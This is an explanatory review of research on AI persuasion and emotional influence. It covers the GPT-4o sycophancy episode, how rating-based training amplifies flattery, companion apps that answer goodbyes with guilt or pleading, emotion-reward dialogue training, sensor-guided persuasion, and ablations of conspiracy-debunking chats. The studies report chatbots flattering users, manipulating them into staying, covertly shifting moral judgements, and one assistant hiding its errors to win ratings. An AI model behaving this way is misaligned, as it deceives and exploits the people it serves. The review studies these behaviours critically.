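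Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured much the same approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

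OpenAI's update is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but the evidence about what caused the flattery is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including some to memory, and the company did not report a test that removed only the user-feedback reward. It also did not measure whether the flattery changed what anyone believed or did.

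### What people's ratings reward

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with real people. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies in an earlier study. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the participants compared versions of the model without knowing which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned versions to the original, and those versions were also more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Tailoring the model to each person's ratings added little to training on everyone's ratings together, so many people seem to reward these traits.

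Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-4o to simulate each participant. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but predicted individual judgements poorly. This matters for the work of Williams and colleagues, because targeting depends on how particular users react.

Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect once training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the usual form of reinforcement learning, which keeps the model close to its starting point. In the simplest case, where every sycophantic reply earns the same amount more than every other reply, the result is

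new odds of sycophancy = old odds × e^(extra reward / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model back. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. If agreement earns one extra point and β is 0.5, the odds rise about 7.4-fold and the model agrees 65% of the time.

Sycophancy also remained common after the GPT-4o episode. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, talking to a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A chatbot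 that simply agrees with people can therefore influence what they intend to do and gain their approval.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in 1.5 million everyday conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It used automated classifiers to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

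In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words in ways that conflicted with their values, and these users often expressed regret. Approval is a poor safeguard against false beliefs because people can withdraw it only once they notice that something has gone wrong.

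These are correlations, and users might have liked a more careful reply just as much. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to provoke harmful deference, and checked which replies the reward model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not substantially change how often replies were problematic. So a broader reward can avoid much of the bias in raw thumbs-up data, though this one did not correct the problem. All of these measurements are of models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

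### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Companies also care about forms of user approval other than thumbs-up clicks. Apps that offer an AI friend or partner earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when people keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what such apps do when the user says goodbye.

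The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps, 200 times per app. After four exchanges, it said goodbye, and two researchers classified the app's reply. Five of the apps gave manipulative replies 37.4% of the time on average. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none.

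De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 US adults, who each talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 their intention to stop using the app and their intention to criticise it to others.

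| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in a description) | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
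| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. Another 3% of replies ignored the goodbye, which the experiments did not test.

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The hint worked best, adding 82 seconds on average, and it did not significantly increase people's intention to quit or criticise the app. Grabbing the user's arm and pleading not to be left increased both intentions the most, and also made people more likely to think that the company deserved to be sued. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but apparently not enough to put them off. They were imagining that they used a fictional app, so their ratings don't show how many real customers would leave.

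Part of the hint's advantage may be mechanical, because someone who wants to hear the one more thing has to send another message, whereas a neutral farewell needs no reply. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less eager to go than people with their own reason to leave.

People who stayed were not necessarily enjoying themselves. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply and found that users repeated their intention to leave in 75% of them. Many were being polite, while others stayed to argue or complain. In participants' ratings of their feelings, anger was associated with sending more messages, but not with staying longer. Curiosity was associated with the effect of the hint, but neither guilt nor enjoyment was associated with the effect of any tactic.

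Guilt may matter more in longer relationships. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one participant said that studying was tiring, the chatbot replied that it worried about being abandoned when life got better. Several participants described feeling responsible for their companion's happiness. The group was small and recruited largely through online communities, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

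A third experiment by De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked about equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it does not seem to need a long build-up. Because the experiments always placed the tactic right after the goodbye, they do not show whether the same words would have kept people talking if the companion had used them earlier. They also changed the wording and tone together, so they cannot isolate the effect of either.

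### Did the apps learn these tactics?

The study of companion apps does not show that the apps learned these tactics through training. De Freitas and colleagues say the behaviour could have come from training for engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. They also say it is unclear whether the designers know how common it is. A model could also have learned clingy farewells from fiction and other human writing.

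Comparing the apps reveals little about whether training causes this behavior. Flourish did not use the tactics, so a companion app can do without them, but its purpose and business model differ from those of the other apps, as its training may. Williams and colleagues note that Chai's developer has described training its chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate among the five apps that used the tactics. If such training were the main cause, one would expect a higher rate, although the audited version may have been trained with a different method.

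A companion's behavior may sometimes come from the character it was given. One of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed tried to end a relationship with a possessive AI companion, which then threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the model may have been acting out that role.

Developers could investigate the cause by testing a model before and after training it for engagement, with the same character and instructions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides a suitable checklist of behaviors for a model acting as judge, including withholding information to create a cliffhanger, leaving topics unfinished and making users feel guilty for being away.

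## Experiments on tone and emotional adaptation

To learn whether tone alone persuades people, researchers would have to vary the tone and keep the argument the same. A companion app that pleads with a user to stay and one that says a plain goodbye differ in both content and tone, so comparing them can't show the effect of tone by itself.

### Training on predicted emotion

A chatbot can learn tone from a reward. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces LUSTER, a system that helps people look up and book things such as hotels and restaurants. Before each reply, LUSTER sorts the user's emotion into one of seven categories, such as dissatisfied or excited. It then works out what the user wants, searches a database, and chooses its next action and one of five tones (neutral, compassionate, apologetic, enthusiastic or appreciative).

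During training, LUSTER drafts several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion. A positive emotion scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. The reward, which Feng and colleagues call the emotion advantage, compares each draft with the others:

emotion advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose one of three drafts pleases the user (a score of 1) and the other two leave them neutral (0). The average is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47, so the first draft has an emotion advantage of 1.41 and the others −0.71 each. Comparing drafts matters because someone furious about a failed booking will react badly to most replies. Raw scores would penalise nearly all of them, while the emotion advantage is still highest for the one that upsets the user least.

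This reward covers only the next reply. A second reward covers the whole conversation and depends on whether the user gets what they asked for. The table shows how simulated users fared with versions of LUSTER built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Sentiment is the average emotion score.

| Version | Tasks completed | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion labels, no reinforcement learning | 54.4% | 0.327 |
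| Emotion labels only | 54.7% | 0.342 |
| Emotion labels and emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 |
| Emotion labels and task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| Emotion labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 |

Rewarding only emotion produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. The replies also omitted or invented details slightly more often. Williams and colleagues saw a stronger form of this problem in a booking assistant they trained, which hid its errors to earn better ratings. But with a different base model, rewarding only emotion raised task completion from 47.2% to 49.8%, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

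Feng and colleagues also had people use the finished system, who then rated their feelings at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the version in the table's first row, but the researchers do not report this difference as significant. The finished system asked for clarification in 72.7% of conversations, compared with 53.1% for the first-row version, and ended warmly in 22.2%, compared with 10.2%. So the path of its conversations had changed as well as its tone, and some of this change may come from the task reward.

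*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with a simulated user's mood as the only goal. The user had a persona, a problem and a hidden intention, and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every message. The final score set the overall reward. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support, about level with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. In everyday chat, the trained model scored 62.1 and GPT-4o 80.9, so part of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of conversation.

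Neither system was trained to change anyone's beliefs. The experiments show that a model can learn to improve a simulated listener's mood, but not that people in a better mood are easier to persuade.

### Heart rate and pupil size

Sensors in a headset or watch could help a chatbot detect feelings that a user's words don't reveal. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested this with 24 people aged 18 to 40, recruited through a university. Each person wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes each with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Participants first rated 20 statements on everyday topics, such as social media and the cost of living, from 1 to 7. They then picked four on which they held a clear view, and the chatbot argued the opposite in replies of at most two sentences.

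In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, it had neither the signals nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout and did not know during the first two conversations that the chatbot could receive the headset's readings.

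In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing on and 2.33 with sensing off, a gap of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, people shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing on (53%) and 12 of 46 with it off (26%), excluding three conversations in which the participant started out neutral. The average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing on. In six conversations in each condition, people shifted away from the chatbot's position.

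Turning sensing off removed both the signals and the instruction to adapt, so the sensors may not explain the difference. A chatbot that tries to judge its listener's state might do better even if it has only their words to go on. It might also do equally well if it received another person's heart rate instead of the listener's.

An earlier test by the same researchers provides a little evidence. For 63 remarks that five people had made while their heart rates were raised, the researchers generated replies with and without the signals and the instruction. Four researchers then judged whether each reply adapted to the speaker's emotion, without knowing which replies had used the signals and the instruction.

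| What the chatbot received | Judgements that the reply adapted to emotion |
|---|---|
| Signals and instruction | 99.6% |
| Instruction only | 15.1% |
| Signals only | 2.8% |
| Neither | 7.1% |

The instruction had little visible effect without signals to apply it to, so the instruction alone is less likely to explain the main result. But the judges assessed the style of the replies, and nobody measured whether they changed opinions. The test also doesn't show that the chatbot read emotions correctly. A model told to infer a feeling from a number will probably name one even if the number is meaningless. Giving some participants' chatbots signals recorded from another person would show whether accurate sensing matters.

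Sensing changed the course of the conversation as well as the chatbot's tone. Replies were about as long in both conditions, but 67.9% contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 91.9% with it off, and conversations were 0.77 turns shorter on average. The chatbot was asserting more and asking less. This firmer style might itself be persuasive, since Chen and colleagues found that confident wording helped persuade real people on ChangeMyView. Wei, Qu and colleagues did not count the claims in the replies, so the facts they presented may have differed too. People reported slightly more negative emotion with sensing on, so the chatbot does not seem to have persuaded them by improving their mood.

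The sample is also very small. The confidence interval for the extra shift in opinion runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, so the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to large. Each conversation covered a different topic chosen by the participant, and with only 24 people, a few firmly held opinions in one condition could noticeably change the result.

Before the third conversation, the experimenter told participants about the sensing. Ratings of persuasiveness then dropped by an estimated 1.57 points, and the gap between sensing on and off shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. The amount participants changed their opinions showed no matching drop. However, participants always learned about the sensing halfway through, when they had already argued with the chatbot twice and may have been tired of it. Wei, Qu and colleagues chose this order because people cannot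 forget what they have learned, but telling a random half of the participants at the start would have avoided the problem.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) did randomise a disclosure, in an experiment with 1,500 people. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced persuasion by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale and made the chatbot seem less warm and more manipulative. In the headset study, by contrast, participants already knew that the chatbot was arguing against them and learned only about the sensors from the disclosure.

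### Eight personalities raising money

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested tone with more people. They had 360 adults in the UK and the EU talk for three minutes to GPT-4o, which was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. For each person, GPT-4o had one of eight personalities, which combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational reasoning. Afterwards, each person received a virtual €10 and decided how much to donate.

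Donations did not differ significantly across the eight chatbot personalities (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and explained about 1% of the variation in donations. Manner and reasoning made no detectable difference.

The chatbots had a much clearer effect on how people felt. Their personality accounted for about 18% of the variation in how pleasant people's mood was afterwards, mostly because the pessimistic chatbots made people feel worse. People also found pessimistic chatbots slightly less trustworthy and competent. Chatbots that reasoned with statistics seemed more competent than emotional ones.

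People who trusted the chatbot more, or rated it as more competent, also donated more, by €0.97 for each extra point of trust and €0.92 for each extra point of competence. The chatbot's pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and competence by 0.37, so if these links were causal, it should have reduced donations by about €0.55 per person. Donations rose slightly instead. It is more likely that most of the correlation arose because generous people, or people who liked the cause, also thought better of the chatbot.

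Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic chatbots made people feel bad and that people donated to feel better. They warn of "affective dark patterns", designs that exploit users' emotions. Their explanation is plausible, but the study offers only weak evidence for it. The difference in donations is barely detectable, and, contrary to this explanation, participants who felt better after the conversation gave more than those who felt worse. The researchers did not test whether low mood led to giving, and they call their explanation only a possibility.

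The experiment also changed more than tone. Optimistic chatbots told success stories, while pessimistic ones spoke of loss and death and never mentioned hope. Rational chatbots cited statistics and emotional ones told personal stories, and both were told to make up realistic examples. Submissive chatbots were supposed to ask frequent questions and authoritative ones none. Because the facts, the tone and the course of the conversation all varied together, the experiment could not have shown why one personality raised more money, even if one clearly had. The lack of a clear winner is more informative, because it shows that even these combined changes made little difference to donations.

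The study does not rule out an effect of tone, however. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% recognised the chatbot's attitude, but only 59% recognised whether it was authoritative or submissive. When a chatbot was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter noticed the submissiveness. The chatbots may therefore not have conveyed the manner the researchers wanted to test. The researchers also planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects, and only about 45 people talked to each personality, so the study could have missed smaller effects. It also had no comparison group without a fundraising conversation, so it cannot show whether any of the chatbots increased donations.

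### Empathy in exercise coaching

Warmth has little time to build trust in a three-minute chat, so a slower effect might appear only over weeks. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied inactive people who wanted to exercise more. Participants talked to a GPT-4o coach on WhatsApp every two days for six weeks. The coach had three versions, which changed weekly, so each person was due to talk to every version in two separate weeks. All three followed the same conversation plan, with check-in questions, personal advice and short stress-relief exercises.

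One version had instructions not to show empathy. The standard version could express the empathy GPT-4o usually shows. In the third version, a classifier looked for openings for empathy, such as a user saying "I could have done better". The system then used each type of response, such as praise or acceptance, about as often as health professionals had in an earlier study.

| Average for each version | No empathy | Standard | Added empathy |
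|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps (self-reported) | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

None of these averages differed significantly. But when Li and colleagues accounted for time in the study, intention and confidence each rose by an extra 0.011 points per day with added empathy compared with none. Over six weeks, that would amount to nearly half a point on the five-point scale. The statistical evidence is thin (p = 0.031 and p = 0.047), especially since the researchers looked at many outcomes. Nobody used the empathetic coach for six weeks in a row, so the result means that this version compared better with the others later in the study, which is weaker evidence than steady improvement under one coach.

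Participants' daily step counts rose by about 69 each day of the study, whichever coach they had, and were roughly 2,900 higher by the end. But the study had no group without a coach, and people had joined because they wanted to be more active. One participant felt pressure to exercise because the chatbot would ask about it again, and others also liked being held to account. This accountability depends on when the conversations happen and what they cover, and a blunt coach can provide it too.

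The study began with 33 people, but the main results cover only 13 of them. Most of the others dropped out before trying every version. Among 18 people who did not finish, nine had last talked to the version without empathy, six to the standard one and three to the one with added empathy. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that empathy keeps people engaged. It may be, but chance could easily produce such a split in so small a group.

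Many participants did not notice that the coach's empathy was changing, and some rated the version without empathy as the most empathetic. An analysis of the conversations using Gemini 2.5 Pro found clearly less empathy in that version, but no significant difference between the other two. Li and colleagues argue that warmth can influence people who don't notice it. They may be right, in which case asking users about tone is a poor way to study it. But evidence of such an influence would have to come from people's behavior, and in this study the steps they reported did not differ reliably between versions.

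### Moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, participants spoke for five minutes with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model, which replied in text. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, without revealing its aim. For the other four, a control chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

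The chatbot pushed 26 of the people who completed the follow-up towards strictness on at least one act. Their average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. Among the 47 people pushed towards leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Average ratings in the control condition barely changed. The persuasive chatbot had less influence on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

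Tone cannot explain this effect, because both chatbots had instructions to be respectful, neutral, calm and concise, and to end each reply with a question. The chatbots differed in their subject and in the considerations they raised, such as irreversible harm when arguing for strictness or pressure on the wrongdoer when arguing for leniency. The experiment suggests that a chatbot can shift judgements in a calm tone, though it doesn't show whether a warmer tone would have worked better. The control chatbot did not discuss the act, so part of the shift may come simply from thinking about the act for five minutes.

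The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is also where regression to the mean would take them. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings into those that started above and below 5. Neither group changed significantly during the session, but the ratings the chatbot argued about did, so the immediate effect looks real.

It is less certain that the effect lasted. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered held steady over the next two weeks, which Teng and colleagues take as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the high control ratings fell over the same period without any persuasion, narrowing the gap between the groups, so some of the leniency seen after two weeks would probably have appeared anyway. The researchers also describe the effect as growing stronger with time, although the changes between the end of the session and the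 follow-up were not significant.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing. The researchers infer that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That is possible, but someone can notice an argument and still like the person making it. The result also raises doubts about the headset study's main measure, because a chatbot that had made small talk about pets was rated as convincing as one that had changed people's moral judgements.

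### How firm is the evidence on tone?

None of these experiments changed only the tone of an argument. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) came closer, using chatbots that gave consistent facts about public spending and differed only in whether they appealed to pacifist or fiscally conservative values. The small, exploratory experiment found a backfire effect, in which people move away from the position the chatbot supports. However, an appeal to values changes the argument as well as its tone. Li and colleagues suggest a stricter method, in which one model writes the content of each reply and then rewrites it with more or less empathy.

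The evidence is strongest that tone affects how people feel and what they think of the chatbot. In the charity experiment, pessimism clearly worsened people's mood, although the stories of loss may have contributed as much as the gloomy wording. Effects on trust and perceived competence were smaller.

Evidence that tone changes opinions is much weaker. The most direct support comes from the headset study, which had 24 participants, a control condition that removed two things at once, and a chatbot that also asked fewer questions. Rapport may help in some settings. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people who watched a chatbot persuade another AI about eating habits changed their own attitudes more if the conversation had begun with an icebreaker. More emotion does not seem to help reliably, since *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026)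 cites earlier studies in which emotional messages appeared less persuasive than logical ones.

There is no clear effect on people's actions in either direction. The charity experiment used virtual money, and the coaching study relied on 13 people to report their own steps, so both could have missed a modest effect on real behaviour.

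## Experiments that remove facts, length or dialogue

Researchers can also find out what makes a chatbot persuasive by removing one part at a time from a conversation that already persuades people. They have done this most thoroughly with conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

### The 2024 finding

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory and responded to their reasons over three rounds of chat. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The result was surprising because influential theories held that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence.

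The study's main finding looks sound despite later problems with its data. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers told the journal *Science* they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected version they released in September 2026 covers 2,044 believers and still shows a fall in belief of about 20%, according to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

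### Eight versions of one conversation

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then tried to find out why these conversations work. In their first experiment, a model condensed each person's theory into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covers 1,290 US adults whose ratings were at least 50 and averaged 82. They had a three-round chat with GPT-4, in one of eight randomly assigned versions, and then rated the sentence again.

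The table shows the standard version and the five versions in which the researchers changed the conversation or how they presented it. The last column compares each version's fall in belief with the standard version's, after adjusting for small differences in starting belief. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | Share of standard effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
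| Standard | – | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | – |
| Inform only | Chatbot told to give accurate information, with no mention of persuading | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | 105% (69 to 151) |
| Short | Chatbot told to keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | 124% (88 to 173) |
| Debate | Participants told they would debate the AI | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | 106% (70 to 151) |
| Stated aim | Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | 84% (49 to 125) |
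| No facts | Chatbot told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | 35% (1 to 72) |

The remaining two versions changed how belief was measured. In the original procedure, the statement people rated could include the evidence they had cited, so a lower rating might have meant only that they had given up one bad piece of evidence. Belief still fell by 13.3 points when the statement left out such details, and by 10.3 points when people rated their belief before listing their evidence, so the effect does not seem to depend on either feature of the procedure.

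The inform-only version also comes closer to isolating tone than the experiments on emotional adaptation did. GPT-4o rated the chatbot's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which the researchers combined into five groups. The inform-only chatbot scored 1.42 standard deviations lower than the standard version on building rapport and finding common ground, but about the same on facts and evidence. Removing much of the warmth did not noticeably weaken the effect. However, removing the instruction to persuade may have made less difference than it seems, because the chatbot still had to explain why each of the person's claims was true or false.

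The short version also cut most of the rapport. The chatbot's text fell from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its factual claims fell from 26.2 to 17.7. In a separate study of British policy issues, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, so 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. But the short version did an estimated 2.7 points better than the standard one, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 better. This is only a rough comparison because the two studies counted claims differently. Further claims may add little once a chatbot has answered someone's main reasons for a belief.

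### Stories instead of evidence

In the no-facts version, the chatbot had to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but was not allowed to use counterevidence, critical thinking or alternative explanations. It mostly complied, making an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

It told stories and drew analogies instead, scoring 1.83 standard deviations higher on these than the standard chatbot. It appealed to empathy in 91% of its first messages, for example by asking people to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. Its rapport score was almost the same as the standard chatbot's, yet participants' belief fell about a third as much as it did with the standard chatbot. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version.

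Even the 3.8-point fall may overstate how well the stories worked. This experiment had no control group, and in the second experiment people who chatted about an unrelated topic lowered their ratings by 1.4 points anyway.

The result counts against the idea that a chatbot can talk people out of firm beliefs through manner alone. But it is not a fair test of how persuasive a story can be, because the chatbot's instructions covered what to avoid and not how to tell a good story. Someone who has just laid out their evidence may also feel dismissed by a reply that ignores it.

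The instructions also banned facts, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments conducted when facts were scarce, soon after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. When little was known, the chatbot warned against jumping to conclusions and encouraged people to question their evidence. Across the two experiments, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about seven points more than in a control group. That suggests sound reasoning can account for some of the effect, although the chatbot also used whatever facts it had.

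Costello and colleagues also checked which of the chatbot's strategies were associated with larger falls in belief. Each standard-deviation increase in the use of facts and evidence was associated with a further fall of 4.9 points, and the same increase in citing sources and experts with 3.2 points. Rapport, stories and empathy had no clear association. Participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited the chatbot's facts and logic. Both results are weaker evidence than the experiment, because the first is a correlation and people don't always know what persuaded them.

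### What removing an ingredient can show

If a conversation persuades just as well without a feature, that feature is not necessary, but it may still add something. This experiment could easily have missed a modest contribution. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. Based on the published standard errors, a true loss of 3 points would have reached statistical significance only about one time in four.

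On average, the six versions that kept the facts did 0.6 points better than the standard version, with an interval from 2.1 points worse to 3.3 points better. Most of these changes therefore probably reduced persuasion only a little, though one of them could have caused a real loss that the average doesn't show.

One feature of a conversation can also make up for the loss of another. If either a friendly manner or a detailed answer is enough to keep a sceptical person reading, removing one would make no difference, but removing both might ruin the conversation. Costello and colleagues did not deliberately remove features in combination, and they acknowledge that individual features may contribute to a smaller degree.

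Trust in AI seems to help persuasion without being necessary for it. The researchers pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. Among those with low trust in AI (one standard deviation below average), the conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points more than a control conversation did. Among those with high trust, the difference was 17.4 points. People who trust AI may differ in other ways, so trust itself may not explain the whole gap.

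The version with a stated aim had an estimated loss of 1.8 points, but this estimate is uncertain, with an interval from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. A 6.1-point loss would be close to the 6.8-point loss that *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found among people told about a chatbot's persuasive intent. The instructions also still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", as they did in the debate version. Participants therefore learned what the chatbot was trying to do but were given no reason to think it was biased.

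In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. People don't have to know that the chatbot is an AI to be persuaded by it. Costello and colleagues report that *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found similar falls in belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

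### One message instead of a conversation

The second experiment in *Just the Facts* tested the effect of the conversation itself. It involved 903 people and used GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Some people had the standard three-round chat, while others read a single message that GPT-5.2 wrote in response to the reasons they had given. A control group chatted about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system.

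Belief fell by 14.6 points after the chat, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. Subtracting the control group's drop leaves an effect of about 13.2 points for the chat and 10.4 for the message. After adjusting for starting belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the chat's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

The difference between the two is not statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.081), but that doesn't mean they worked equally well. The researchers' Bayesian analysis gives a 97% probability that the chat worked better, but only a 7% probability that it was ahead by more than five points. The back-and-forth probably adds something, but most of the effect probably doesn't depend on it.

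More people dropped out of the chat (5.1%) than stopped after the single message (0.8%), which could have inflated the chat's measured effect if the people who left were the ones it hadn't persuaded. When the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, the chat's effect shrank to 12.5 points and the message's stayed at 10.3.

Before receiving the single message, participants had written two answers, one describing their theory and one giving their evidence. The message replied to both, so the exchange was essentially a one-turn conversation. The experiment shows that most of the effect doesn't require further turns, but not that a chatbot could do as well without any input from the person.

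A generic text seems to do much worse. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, another group read a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information about the event. According to New Atlas, the conversation was roughly five to seven times as effective, so the fact sheet lowered belief by only about a point. Together with the single-message result, this suggests that answering a person's own reasons matters more than continuing to talk. The comparison is indirect, because the events, models and theories all differed. Adding a generic message to the *Just the Facts* experiment would test the idea directly.

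### Why British policy issues looked different

On British policy issues, conversations moved people 41% further than single messages did with GPT-4o and 52% further with GPT-4.5. This means the messages kept 71% and 66% of the conversations' effect, respectively, and both figures are well within the 58% to 101% interval from the conspiracy experiment. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two experiments comes from reporting one result as the gain from conversation and the other as the share of its effect that messages kept.

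If the difference is real, it may simply come from the formats. The British conversations had far more room for arguments than the 200-word messages did, whereas the conspiracy message was compared with only three rounds of chat, and the instructions for writing it set no word limit.

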